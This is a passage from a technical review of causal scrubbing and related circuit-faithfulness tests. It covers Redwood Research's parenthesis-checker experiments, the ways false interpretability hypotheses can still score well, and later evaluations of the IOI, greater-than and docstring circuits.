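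The string "())(" shows why the limit on *b* matters. At position 4, the prefix share is one third and the suffix share is 1, so the adjusted proportion is 1 − (2/3)*b*. This is above 0.5 as long as *b* is less than 0.75, which is the limit of (4 − 1)/4. If *b* were larger, the new test would miss the unclosed parenthesis at the end.

The two tests also disagree on strings such as "())))(", which has two opening parentheses and four closing ones. It ends with an opening parenthesis, so *p*(6) is 1 and the ordinary horizon test fails. But if 70 percent of head 0.0's attention at position 6 went to the prefix, the adjusted proportion would be 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.44, and the adjusted test would pass.

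The network behaves more like the adjusted test. When the researchers plotted head 2.1's effect on the answer against the highest *p* in each string, they found that the head gives no clear evidence of imbalance for many strings that end with an opening parenthesis. These strings often have far more closing parentheses than opening ones, so head 0.0 spreads most of its attention over closing parentheses even at the last position. The network can still reject these strings through head 2.0, because the counts are unequal. Head 2.1's effect had a much clearer relationship with the highest adjusted proportion. Signs of the problem were already visible in an earlier plot, where head 2.1 sometimes favoured "balanced" on strings that failed both tests.

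With the adjusted test, the score in experiment 3b rose from 77 to 84 percent, and the loss fell from 0.97 to 0.68. The improvement came from balanced strings. Chan and colleagues attribute it mainly to removing stray signals like the one in "((()", rather than to better treatment of strings like "())))(".

Experiment 1b supports this explanation. When a position passes the ordinary test but fails the adjusted one, the prefix must have a larger share of opening parentheses than the suffix, and the whole string must have more opening parentheses than closing ones. A balanced string cannot contain such a position. In experiment 1b, a balanced reference string requires head 2.1 to run on a single string that passes the horizon test everywhere, which also rules these positions out. If the gain came from removing stray signals, the adjusted test should do little for experiment 1b. When the researchers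 tried it, the loss went from 0.30 to 0.33, which is not a significant change.

The researchers had thought 1b might improve a little, because the adjusted test no longer picks strings whose horizon failure head 2.1 does not detect. This matters most when heads 1.0 and 2.0 should signal a pass and head 2.1 a failure. Few strings in the dataset fail the horizon test but pass the start-and-count test, which they suggested was why 1b did not improve.

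The adjusted proportion removed only 0.29 of the 0.67 that specifying the input to head 2.1 position by position had added to the loss of experiment 1b. Part of the remaining 0.38 may come from other irregularities in head 0.0's attention, since the formula still treats attention as even within the prefix and within the suffix. The description of the head's attention also holds only at opening parentheses.

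The researchers could have gone further and estimated each position's attention share separately. They expected this to match the network's imperfect shortcuts more closely and possibly to help predict which strings would fool it. They kept the simpler description because it was easier to understand. Two other variants, 3c and 3d, also scored higher than 3a, but for reasons the researchers considered illegitimate.

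### Both halves together

Experiment 4 combines the account of heads 1.0 and 2.0 from experiment 2b with the account of head 2.1 from 3b. A single run of this hypothesis can use up to 51 different strings:

- Four supply head 1.0, and another four supply head 2.0.
- Up to 42 supply head 2.1, one for each of the 40 parentheses and one each for the start and end markers.
- One supplies everything else that reaches position 0.

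Chan and colleagues' draft gives a general result for how much randomness this involves. The joint entropy of the inputs to a scrubbed run, which measures how unpredictable they are together, equals the entropy of the interpretation's output plus all the information its nodes discard. At most positions, the account of head 2.1 keeps one yes-or-no answer about a string of up to 40 parentheses and discards nearly everything else.

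The combined hypothesis recovered 72 percent, with a loss of 1.22 and an accuracy of 82 percent. The scrubbed model was right more often than the constant predictor, but its loss was more than twice as high because its mistakes were confident. A correct answer can't have a loss above 0.69, so the 18 percent of strings it got wrong must have had an average loss of at least 3.6.

The researchers noticed that the loss was roughly the sum of the losses in the two experiments it combines:

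0.53 + 0.68 = 1.21

The two experiments fall short of 100 percent by 12 and 16 points. Subtracting both shortfalls from 100 gives 72 percent, which matches the measured score. Multiplying the two experiments' scores, which worked well for the induction heads, gives about 74 percent. The measurement isn't precise enough to show which rule fits better, because its standard error of 0.07 corresponds to between one and two percentage points.

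Together, the two sets of replacements seem to increase the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. Adding the losses from experiments 2b and 3b doesn't show that the errors in the two halves are independent, because both experiments start from the basic claim in 1b and the sum counts its loss of 0.30 twice. Relative to 1b, 2b adds 0.23 and 3b adds 0.38. If these increases were independent, the combined loss would be about 0.91. The measured loss is 0.31 higher, a gap of about three standard errors if the errors of the four measurements are unrelated.

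One likely reason is that log loss rises faster as errors add up. Suppose the network gives the correct answer log-odds of 3, for a loss of 0.05. An error that reduces the log-odds to 0 raises the loss to 0.69. A second error of the same size raises it to 3.05, adding almost four times as much loss as the first. On a balanced string, misleading evidence from head 2.0 and from head 2.1 both push the answer towards "unbalanced", so a network that could tolerate either error alone may fail badly with both.

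Small inaccuracies compounded in two ways. Head 2.1 turned rare errors at single positions into frequent errors for whole strings, and the final loss penalised errors from different heads more heavily when they coincided. The researchers said that small imprecisions in their understanding added up as they made the hypothesis more specific.

### Routes and steps that the explanation leaves out

The combined hypothesis still leaves out the route by which head 1.1 seems to pass information about horizon failures to head 2.0. A plot the researchers made before the scrubbing experiments is consistent with such a route. Without it, head 2.0 should favour "balanced" on strings such as "())(", which fail only the horizon test, but it favoured "unbalanced" on about half of them.

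Omitting this route from the explanation loses useful information and can also introduce misleading information. The route is unimportant under the hypothesis, so the algorithm fills it with activations from a random string, and about three quarters of the strings in the dataset are unbalanced. If head 1.1 detects a horizon failure in the random string, it can wrongly signal a failure to head 2.0 even when the reference string is balanced. The researchers left more comprehensive hypotheses, such as one that includes this route, as proposals for future work, so the experiments don't show how many of the missing 28 points the route would recover.

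Other parts of the explanation are vague. Chan and colleagues single out the account of head 2.1's input, which describes what each position should indicate but not which components produce it. They thought that tracing this input to its source, as experiment 2 had done for heads 1.0 and 2.0, would clearly improve the explanation.

The combined hypothesis also leaves untested how the network turns a proportion into a pass or a failure. The informal account assigns this step to the MLP layers. But for the start-and-count test, the hypothesis lets head 0.0's output reach the later heads through any components in between, and for the horizon test it starts from the finished residual stream. A much more detailed hypothesis could describe how individual neurons compute the two results. The researchers believed causal scrubbing could test such a hypothesis but had not tried it.

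The researchers also did not scrub their account of how head 0.0 computes the proportion. Experiment 2b tested the direction in which the result appears, but not the attention pattern that produces it. They noted that their claims about this calculation were specific enough to test with causal scrubbing.

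## How a wrong explanation can score well

The parenthesis experiments magnified small errors, but causal scrubbing can also score an explanation that is false, or that omits something important, as highly as a correct one. When Redwood Research published the method, it described several ways this can happen, one of which had occurred in its own parenthesis experiments.

Most of these failures happen because scrubbing breaks every correlation that the hypothesis leaves out. Some of those correlations make the network perform worse, and breaking them improves the score. A high score therefore doesn't show that the missing correlations were unimportant.

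### Features that nearly coincide

The algorithm uses a feature only to decide which inputs can replace each other. If two features have the same value on every input in the dataset, they sort the inputs into the same groups, and the score is the same whichever one the researchers name. If the features mostly coincide, naming the wrong one lowers the score only slightly. Experiment 1a, for example, described heads 1.0 and 2.0 incorrectly and scored five points below 1b.

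Suppose a component detects feature A, but researchers label it a detector of B. In this invented example, each feature is present in half of the inputs, and the two agree on 95 percent of them. A replacement input that matches the reference input on B will also match it on A with probability

0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

The component therefore receives a wrong value of A in fewer than one run in ten. Half of these errors fall on the inputs where A and B differ, although such inputs make up only 5 percent of the data. On these rare inputs, the replacement has the wrong value of A 95 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent on ordinary inputs. Researchers could expose the mistake by scoring the rare inputs separately, but they would still have to draw replacements from the whole dataset. A and B are always opposite among the rare inputs, so if replacements came only from those, any replacement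 that matched on B would also match on A, and the test would miss the mistake.

How much the wrong label matters depends on what the explanation is for. The label predicts the component's behaviour well on similar data, but could fail badly on data where A and B often differ.

A very detailed hypothesis can pass without being tested, for a related reason. Redwood's example is a hypothesis about texts with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular last name at positions 13, 46 and 234. Probably only one text in a web dataset fits this description. The algorithm can then only draw the reference text, so it changes nothing, and the hypothesis passes whether or not it is true. Researchers could avoid this if they could generate new texts with the required property.

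### Parts that work against the behaviour

Some components suppress a behaviour that others produce. In the indirect object identification circuit, which GPT-2 uses to choose between two names, the "negative name mover" heads work against the heads that promote the correct name. This opposition can help if the network relies on a rule of thumb that doesn't always apply, but it lowers performance on inputs where the rule does apply. If researchers test an explanation on just those inputs and leave out the opposing heads, they can overestimate how much of the performance they have explained.

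For example, suppose the heads in a hypothesis add 4 to the log-odds of the correct answer. A component that nobody has found adds 1, and an opposing head subtracts 1, so the total is 4. The hypothesis treats these last two as unimportant, so scrubbing replaces their activations with ones from unrelated inputs. If the replacements have no effect on average, the total is still about 4, and the hypothesis scores close to 100 percent despite missing two components. If the researchers had included the opposing head, the total would have fallen to 3, and they could have inferred from the lower score that something helpful was missing.

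Researchers sometimes also remove the parts they consider relevant and check that performance collapses, as *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports. This can expose a circuit whose parts do nothing, but it would not reveal the gap in the example, because the network does depend on the heads that the hypothesis names.

Nor would it help to compare the network's outputs instead of its losses. A commenter on Redwood Research's appendix proposed this, and one of the developers replied with a counterexample:

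*f*(*x*) = sin(*x*) + sin(*x*) − sin(*x*)

An explanation that includes only one of the positive terms gives the correct output for every *x* but leaves out two thirds of the mechanism.

### Noise that averages away

Networks often use one neuron to represent several features. When a later component reads one of these features, the others interfere much like random noise, which raises the loss. A hypothesis can legitimately treat this interference as unimportant. Scrubbing then replaces it with interference from another input, which is about equally large on average, so the loss should barely change.

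The trouble starts when researchers rewrite the noise as a sum of two terms, *u* and *v*, and the algorithm draws each from a different input. The variance of a sum is

Var(*u* + *v*) = Var(*u*) + Var(*v*) + 2 Cov(*u*, *v*)

Drawing *u* and *v* separately removes the covariance term from the variance of their sum. If *u* and *v* tend to rise and fall together, that term is positive, so removing it reduces the noise. Suppose each is half of a noise term with variance σ². In the real network, their sum has variance σ². With separate draws, it has variance σ²/4 + σ²/4 = σ²/2. Under a squared-error loss, the noise then adds half as much to the expected loss, although the researchers have learned nothing new about the network.

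If *u* and *v* normally cancel each other, drawing them separately instead increases the noise. The direction of the error therefore depends on the correlation the researchers overlooked.

### How experiments 3c and 3d gained points

Redwood's researchers saw noise average away when they tried to make experiment 3a more specific. In 3a, the residual stream that head 2.1 reads at each position comes from a single string with the required horizon result. The stream is a sum of terms, and the researchers believed that only the outputs of attention layer 0, MLP layer 0 and MLP layer 1 matter. They tested two versions of this claim, both of which take the embeddings and the output of attention layer 1 from a random string.

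| Experiment | Source of the three important terms | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | The same matching string as the rest of the stream | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| 3d | One matching string | 0.81 | 81% | 87% |
| 3c | Three different matching strings | 0.69 | 84% | 87% |

The hypotheses tested in experiments 3c and 3d are more specific than the one in 3a and permit more replacements, so they should have scored lower. Instead, 3c scored seven points higher and 3d four points higher.

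The researchers attributed the gains to the stray signals of imbalance that had hurt 3a. In 3a, a string with such a signal supplies the whole stream at its position, so head 2.1 receives the full misleading signal. In 3c, such a string supplies only one term. The other terms usually come from strings without the signal, and they can dilute the signal enough that head 2.1 no longer responds.

The effect can be large. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that 3 percent of permitted strings carry a stray signal at a given position, that the signal is spread equally over four terms, and that head 2.1 responds if at least two of them carry it. When all four terms come from one string, the chance of a false alarm is 3 percent per position, or about 70 percent over 40 positions. When each term comes from a different string, the chance falls to about 0.5 percent per position, or 19 percent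 over 40.

This mixing weakens stray signals more than it weakens evidence of a real horizon failure. At a position that should fail, all three important terms come from strings that fail there, so they still agree. Because scrubbing mainly weakens what the hypothesis leaves out, the scrubbed network can fit the explanation better than the real network does.

The researchers concluded that the gains were not legitimate. If the hypothesis in 3c were correct, it would do no harm to draw the terms from different strings or to draw them all from one matching string. But experiment 3a drew them all from one matching string and recovered only 77 percent.

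The researchers could not have learned this from the score alone. Experiment 3b, which used the adjusted proportion, also recovered 84 percent, and its loss of 0.68 was almost the same as 3c's. They accepted the improvement in 3b because the adjusted proportion describes head 0.0's attention more accurately. They could reject the improvement in 3c only because they knew how the algorithm had mixed the strings.

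In experiment 3d, the output of attention layer 1 comes from a different random string at each position. The loss increased when the researchers took it from the same random string at every position. They reported that this choice made little difference in their other experiments.

### A hypothesis that supplies the answer

Redwood's appendix also describes a guessing game in which a false hypothesis makes a network look much better than it is. Each input consists of a number and a setting, easy or hard, which are equally common. The task is to give the last bit of the number's hash, a scrambled version of the number. A network that can't compute the hash has only an even chance of guessing this bit. It can answer "0", "1" or "I don't know", with these rewards:

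| Setting | Correct | Incorrect | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Hard | 10 | −20 | 0 |

In an easy round, guessing earns ½ × 2 + ½ × (−1) = 0.5 points on average. In a hard round, it would earn ½ × 10 + ½ × (−20) = −5, so it is better to answer "I don't know" and earn nothing. A network that guesses in easy rounds and answers "I don't know" in hard ones averages 0.25 points a round.

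Suppose researchers propose that the network's output represents its own guess in easy rounds and the correct answer in hard rounds. The claim about hard rounds is false, since the network never gives the correct answer in them. But the algorithm uses the hypothesis, which includes the correct answer, to choose replacement inputs.

If the correct answer in a hard round is "1", the algorithm looks for any input to which the hypothesis assigns "1". About half of these are other hard inputs, where the network answers "I don't know". The rest are easy inputs on which the network guesses "1". Whenever the algorithm draws an easy input, the network's guess matches the correct answer to the hard round and earns 10 points.

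Redwood did not give the resulting averages, but they follow from the rewards if the network guesses "0" and "1" equally often:

- Hard rounds: ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5
- Easy rounds: ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.25
- All rounds: (5 + 0.25) / 2 = 2.625

So the scrubbed network earns about 2.6 points a round, more than ten times as much as the original, even though it still can't compute a hash.

A careful researcher would notice such a large mismatch, because a correct hypothesis should leave the average at 0.25. The greater danger is that the surplus hides other mistakes. If the same hypothesis also contained an error that lowered the average by about 2.4 points, the average would return to roughly 0.25, and the hypothesis would look perfect despite both errors.

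### Cancellation in networks that make mistakes

In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023), Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues looked for similar failures in small artificial programs. They had written the programs themselves, so they knew the correct explanation of each.

Causal scrubbing did well in an initial test. The program added four digits in a fixed order, and the researchers tested 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order. The correct hypothesis had a squared error of zero, while shuffling the labels gave an error of 68.2. Swapping the first two digits correctly made no difference, because the program adds them to each other first. Other changes to the order increased the error, and hypotheses that were wrong about more of the steps generally did worse.

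Causal scrubbing failed on a program that was supposed to compute the exclusive or (XOR) of two bits, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The program instead returned the first bit. The researchers tested the false hypothesis that it returned the second bit. This hypothesis implies that the first bit doesn't matter, so the algorithm replaces it at random.

| Input | Correct answer | Program's answer | Original error | Average error after scrubbing |
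|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Scrubbing makes the program worse on two inputs and better on the other two, so the average error remains 0.5. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* calls this "cancellation" and counts it as 100 percent of the loss recovered. Strictly, the percentage is undefined here, because the program's average error is the same with shuffled labels and the formula divides by zero.

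The other example avoids this problem. The inputs are lists of numbers whose last entry is either 1 or −1. A program should return the sum of the list, but it always returns 2 too much. The false hypothesis is that the program ignores the last entry. Scrubbing leaves that entry unchanged half of the time, so the error stays at 2. A quarter of the time, it replaces 1 with −1, which cancels the program's mistake. In the other quarter, it replaces −1 with 1, which raises the error to 4. The average error is still 2, compared with 6 for shuffled labels, so the false hypothesis recovers 100 percent of the loss.

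This result depends on using absolute error. With squared error, the original program would have an average loss of 4 and the scrubbed one 6, so the score would reveal the mistake. Looking at individual inputs would reveal it under either measure, and Scheurer and colleagues recommend doing so. Redwood's researchers told them that Redwood had also begun to look at individual losses.

Perfect cancellation requires a network that makes mistakes, since scrubbing must improve some outputs to offset the damage to others. The parenthesis checker has an average loss of 0.0003, and log loss can't be negative, so scrubbing can hardly improve it. A score near 100 percent would mean that nearly all of its outputs were still right. Redwood's induction model has a loss of 0.160 on the selected tokens, which leaves more room for improvements to offset damage. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prevented this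 cancellation in their retest of the induction heads by averaging the absolute change in loss on each token.

Commenters on the post disagreed about whether an explanation should account for every change in output. One side wanted to explain an average, such as why a network does well on a validation set. For that purpose, a mechanism that changes individual outputs without affecting the average is noise. A critic objected that the same mechanism might matter on other data. For example, a memorised rule left over from training could be harmless on the test set but cause serious errors elsewhere. People who want to predict a network's behaviour on new data therefore have more reason to examine individual outputs.

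Scheurer and colleagues also warn against reading too much into a vague hypothesis. They wrote a program that compares 1/*x* with 1/*y* and reports whether the first is smaller. For positive numbers, this is the same as checking whether *x* is greater than *y*, and a hypothesis with a single node for "*x* is greater than *y*" scored perfectly. The hypothesis gives the correct result but leaves out the reciprocals. Similarly, a single node labelled "sorts the list" fits any sorting method. If the hypothesis instead set out the separate steps of one method and the network used another, causal scrubbing could detect the difference.

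Other formal tests also miss some wrong explanations. In *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev (2023) compared three approaches and found that each accepts some hypotheses that at least one of the others rejects. So causal scrubbing is not always the most permissive of the three.

### Letting an adversary add detail

Shlegeris changed how he described the method in response to the examples. In a comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, he wrote that causal scrubbing computes a prediction from a hypothesis. The prediction is that making all the permitted replacements will leave the average unchanged. A false hypothesis can lead to a true prediction, so a high score doesn't prove the hypothesis. He regretted that Redwood had presented the method as a way to test hypotheses rather than as a way to derive a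 strong prediction from them.

This view also explains why he was unsympathetic to complaints that causal scrubbing is too strict. If a hypothesis implies that certain replacements are harmless and they do harm, something in the hypothesis must be wrong. He was less sure how bad a middling score is.

A hypothesis makes many other predictions, because any subset of the permitted replacements should also be harmless. Shlegeris suggested searching for the permitted experiment that makes the hypothesis look worst. He thought this was equivalent to a proposal in Redwood's appendix, which credits most of the idea to the Alignment Research Center.

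Under that proposal, an adversary (a person or a program) adds detail to a hypothesis and checks whether the score changes. A large change means the original hypothesis left out something that matters. The adversary writes the added detail as a second hypothesis, and an operation called a join combines it with the first. The joined hypothesis permits a replacement only if both hypotheses permit it. Each node in the interpretation graph now holds a pair of values, one from each hypothesis, and a replacement input has to match on both.

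In the guessing game, the adversary can add the setting, so the algorithm must replace hard inputs with hard inputs and easy inputs with easy ones. The network then goes back to answering "I don't know" in every hard round, and the average falls from about 2.6 points to 0.25. The high score had depended on ignoring the setting. An adversary in experiment 3c can likewise require all the terms at a position to come from the same string, which turns the experiment back into 3a and lowers the score from 84 to 77 percent.

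The adversary has to choose the additions carefully. In the XOR example, adding the claim that the first bit always matters would stop all changes to the input, so the error would remain 0.5 and the false hypothesis would seem to pass. The adversary can instead claim that the first bit matters only when the second bit is 1. The inputs 01 and 11 then stay unchanged, and the program gets both wrong. The inputs 00 and 10 still receive random first bits, for an average error of 0.5. The overall error rises to 0.75, which shows that the hypothesis is false. A complete check would require searching over many such additions.

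Redwood's researchers did not expect any efficient procedure to catch every false explanation. They suspected that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm could solve it quickly in all cases. They regard an explanation of a network as an argument that later arguments can overturn, unlike a checked mathematical proof. The adversary looks for those later arguments.

The main unsolved difficulty in joining the original hypothesis with the adversary's is that they may rewrite the network as different graphs. Suppose the original hypothesis splits an activation into *u* + *v*, while the adversary's splits it into *r* + *s*. The sums are equal on every real input, but replacing *u* alone has no obvious counterpart in a graph that contains only *r* and *s*. Joining the hypotheses requires a single graph that can express both, and there may not be one.

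Redwood's researchers called this "a pretty bad problem" because rewriting seemed so important in practice. ARC had worked on essentially the same problem for some time without solving it. Redwood's researchers also thought people probably wouldn't be able to understand the explanations this process produced.

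## Other circuits put to the same kind of test

Both networks in Redwood's experiments are very small, so the gaps in the explanations could be specific to these networks. Researchers have since applied causal scrubbing or related tests to circuits in other networks, including GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from OpenAI. Most of these circuits also left part of the behaviour unexplained.

### The indirect object identification circuit

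GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced this ability, called indirect object identification (IOI), to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before. Others pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the "name mover" heads away from "John", so they attend to "Mary" and copy it. The circuit also includes backup name movers, which take over if the main ones are disabled, and negative name movers, which work against the main ones. The researchers did not study what the MLP layers do.

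Redwood Research credits this work as a strong inspiration for causal scrubbing. Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing every head outside it with its average activation. They then measured the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". The circuit kept 87 percent of the full model's difference.

Variengien later tested the same circuit with causal scrubbing. Every path outside the hypothesis received a sentence with the same template but random names. In his first experiment, information about the real names could pass only through the circuit's heads and any MLP layers along the way. The scrubbed model kept 50 percent of the logit difference.

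His next hypothesis was more specific about the inside of the circuit, where it allowed heads to pass information to one another only directly, with no MLP layers in between. It was more lenient about how the names entered the circuit, since any component could help. The score still fell to 22 percent.

The full model's logit difference is about 3.7, which makes "Mary" roughly 40 times as likely as "John". At 50 percent of that difference, "Mary" is about 6 times as likely, and at 22 percent it is a little more than twice as likely. On this scale, 0 percent means no preference between the two names, so the scores can't be compared directly with Redwood's percentages of loss.

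The results varied greatly from sentence to sentence, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. But with 100 samples, the averages have standard errors of only about 6 points, so the drop from 50 to 22 percent is probably real. Variengien suspected that different names activate different structures in the model.

He gave two reasons why his first score was so far below 87 percent. The first is that random activations do more damage here than averages. The second is that causal scrubbing also restricts paths. The earlier test restricted only heads, so a name mover could receive the correct output of the induction heads by any route, including ones outside the circuit.

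Variengien still thought the circuit was one of the best small sets of paths for describing how the model does the task. But he concluded that many more paths matter, and that nobody had a good way to describe them succinctly. The result lowered his opinion of the explanation but didn't make him strongly question the original claims. In a retrospective comment on the causal scrubbing post, Shlegeris called the IOI results "mediocre".

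### Explanations that held up

Lawrence Chan replied to Shlegeris that causal scrubbing had been fairly successful on very small models. He reported in the discussion under Redwood Research's post that he had written his own implementation and used it to check an explanation of modular addition. He said the results "held up quite well" but gave no score.

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so on a 12-hour clock 9 + 5 = 2. The explanation concerns a small transformer that learned to add *x* and *y* modulo *n*. According to the explanation, the network turns each number into an angle and represents it by its sine and cosine. It combines these to obtain the sine and cosine of the angle for *x* + *y*, and then gives each possible answer *z* a score proportional to

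cos(2π*k*(*x* + *y* − *z*) / *n*)

where *k* is a whole number that sets the frequency. On the 12-hour clock with *k* = 1, the correct answer to 9 + 5 gets cos(0) = 1. The neighbouring answers, 1 and 3, get cos(30°), or about 0.87. The network adds up several frequencies, which widens the gap.

Chan had also checked explanations of networks that combine elements of other mathematical groups, but reported a result only for modular arithmetic. Researchers who later recreated the group experiments for two of the groups reached different conclusions about how those networks work.

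He also mentioned two researchers who had used tests in the style of causal scrubbing to confirm their solutions to two interpretability challenges, in which entrants had to work out what small trained networks computed.

### Statistical tests of six circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) examined six published circuits with statistical tests instead of causal scrubbing. Their check is mostly independent, although one co-author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, had also helped develop causal scrubbing.

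The researchers knew two of the correct circuits in advance because a tool called Tracr had compiled short programs into the weights of a transformer. One program reverses a sequence, and the other computes what proportion of a sequence's tokens are "x".

The other four circuits came from trained models. The IOI circuit and the "greater-than" circuit both came from GPT-2 small. The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. The docstring circuit, from a four-layer model, predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The induction circuit came from a two-layer attention-only model very similar to Redwood's.

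The researchers first tested whether the circuit preserves the model's behaviour. If it does, the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs. They allowed a tolerance of ten percentage points.

To test localisation, they removed the circuit and scored the rest of the network. If the circuit contains everything relevant to the task, those scores should be statistically independent of the full model's.

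The minimality test checks whether every connection in the circuit is needed. It adds random paths to the circuit and measures how much the score changes when one of the new connections is removed. Removing one of the original connections should usually change the score more.

| Circuit | How often it beats the full model | Behaviour preserved | Localised | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded (both) | Identical performance | Pass | Pass | Pass |
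| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The docstring entry is unclear because the study's main results list the circuit as minimal, but its appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's connections had a significant effect.

Failing the first test shows that a circuit is usually worse than the full model, but not by how much. A circuit that was slightly worse on every input would fail completely. Passing the localisation test is weaker evidence than it looks, because a circuit passes whenever the test finds no dependence between the two sets of scores. Shi and colleagues did not study how often the test misses a real dependence.

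The induction circuit came closest to the ideal among the four discovered circuits, but it beat the full model on only 3 percent of inputs. This is compatible with its passing the localisation test if the rest of the network improves predictions only by working with the circuit. Redwood had similarly found that the extra layer 0 routes help the induction heads but can't do induction without them.

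The researchers also found that the IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's connections. The induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30 percent. The discovered circuits are therefore far from arbitrary, even though they fail the stricter tests.

A circuit can be incomplete and still include connections it doesn't need. The researchers could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections, and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

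### How much the ablation method matters

A score also depends on how researchers disable the parts outside a circuit. In early tests of the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced activations with averages over sentences from the task itself. This removed the information about which name was repeated but kept the information that one was, so replacing the heads that detect repetition seemed to do little harm. They switched to averages over sentences with three different names.

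Miller and colleagues studied such choices systematically in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method. They then rescored the IOI circuit under different methods:

- Disabling individual connections instead of whole components gave much higher scores.
- Random activations from other sentences gave lower scores than averages, though the difference was statistically significant only when the researchers disabled whole components.
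- Disabling components at every position in the sentence gave lower scores than respecting the positions that the circuit specifies.

Scores ranged from below 0 percent to above 100 percent across these methods. The method that best matched the circuit as originally described, with specific connections at specific positions, gave a median well above 100 percent, meaning that the circuit's output favored the correct name more strongly than the full model's did.

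These results support one of Variengien's reasons for his low score, since random activations did more damage than averages. They don't confirm his other reason, because he expected restricting the test to paths to lower the score, and switching from components to connections raised it. But Miller and colleagues did not run full causal scrubbing, because it is often too slow to be practical.

Even the order of the arithmetic affects the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. Both average 3, so dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100 percent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging the two gives (200 + 80) / 2 = 140 percent. On real sentences, some individual scores reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model fairly well on average but not on many individual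 sentences.

The correct circuit can depend on the ablation method, as the researchers showed with the hard-coded network that computes the proportion of "x" tokens. One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing, so the connection doesn't belong in the circuit under that method. It does belong under zero ablation, because setting the activation to zero destroys the information.

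An earlier study had scored three automatic search algorithms against the zero-ablation circuits, although the algorithms used or approximated resampling. None fully recovered those circuits. When Miller and colleagues scored the algorithms against the resampling circuits instead, and ran them all on individual connections, all three recovered the circuits perfectly.

The ablation method therefore partly determines what a circuit must explain. Under zero ablation, the IOI circuit must include the components that carry the information that a name should come next. Replacing activations with averages over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to determine which name the model predicts.

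Shi and colleagues found a related effect on the IOI and greater-than tasks, where removing the entire model did less damage than removing only the circuit. As for most of their circuits, they removed activations by replacing them with ones from a similar input with key words changed. The effect disappeared when they used zero ablation instead, and they concluded that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

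More recent work varies the ablation method. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) keeps each set of attention heads fixed and measures its effect under several kinds of replacement, instead of assuming that a single circuit will remain valid under all of them.

### Causal abstraction and swaps that change the answer

Causal abstraction closely resembles causal scrubbing, but its swaps, called interchange interventions, include ones that should change the network's answer.

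The earlier toy network can illustrate this. It checks whether the first or second of three numbers exceeds 3. On the input (5, 2, 7), only the first check succeeds, so the answer is True. If the experimenter gives component A its activation from (1, 2, 7), both checks should fail and the answer change to False.

If a network ignored its input and always answered True, no swap permitted by causal scrubbing could change its output. Its average loss would therefore stay the same, even if the hypothesis wrongly described an elaborate mechanism. An interchange intervention would reveal the mistake.

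A reader of Redwood Research's post asked whether causal scrubbing could include such swaps. One of the developers replied that it might be a good idea, but that the swaps could push the network into states it doesn't normally reach. A correct explanation of its normal behaviour might then fail the test.

Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction also handle errors differently. Early work on causal abstraction reported the largest set of inputs on which a hypothesis made perfect predictions, whereas causal scrubbing averages over all inputs. A commenter first listed the number of simultaneous interventions as another difference, but later corrected this because newer work on causal abstraction also combines several interventions. Causal scrubbing still differs from causal abstraction by giving each path through the network its own input.

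### Circuit evaluations in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, researchers had begun to build shared benchmarks for methods that find circuits. *MIB* (2025) uses two heavily studied tasks, IOI and arithmetic, and two multiple-choice tasks that researchers had not studied in this way. The new tasks guard against methods that work only on familiar examples. According to *MIB*, the best methods for locating circuits either estimate each component's contribution to the output or learn which components to switch off.

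A good ranking on such a benchmark does not show that a circuit is complete. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a circuit can capture the main mechanism while components outside it handle unusual cases or make the computation more robust.

Some recent studies therefore measure completeness separately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines two scores, where *m* is the network's average performance with only the named parts intact:

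faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(full network) − *m*(nothing))

completeness = (*m*(everything except the circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(full network) − *m*(nothing))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better. Suppose a network has two pathways that can each produce the answer alone. A circuit containing only one of them has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1 because the other pathway still produces the answer when the circuit is removed.

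*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports this kind of gap in practice. The researchers extracted circuits for 16 prompts in the style of children's stories, adding neurons one at a time up to 50. With 20 neurons, the circuits gave the expected next word an average of 101 percent of its probability in the full model, and 14 of the 16 reached at least 95 percent. When the researchers removed the circuits from the model, the word kept a median of 12 percent of its original probability, and only 11 of the 16 removals reduced it to 20 percent or less.

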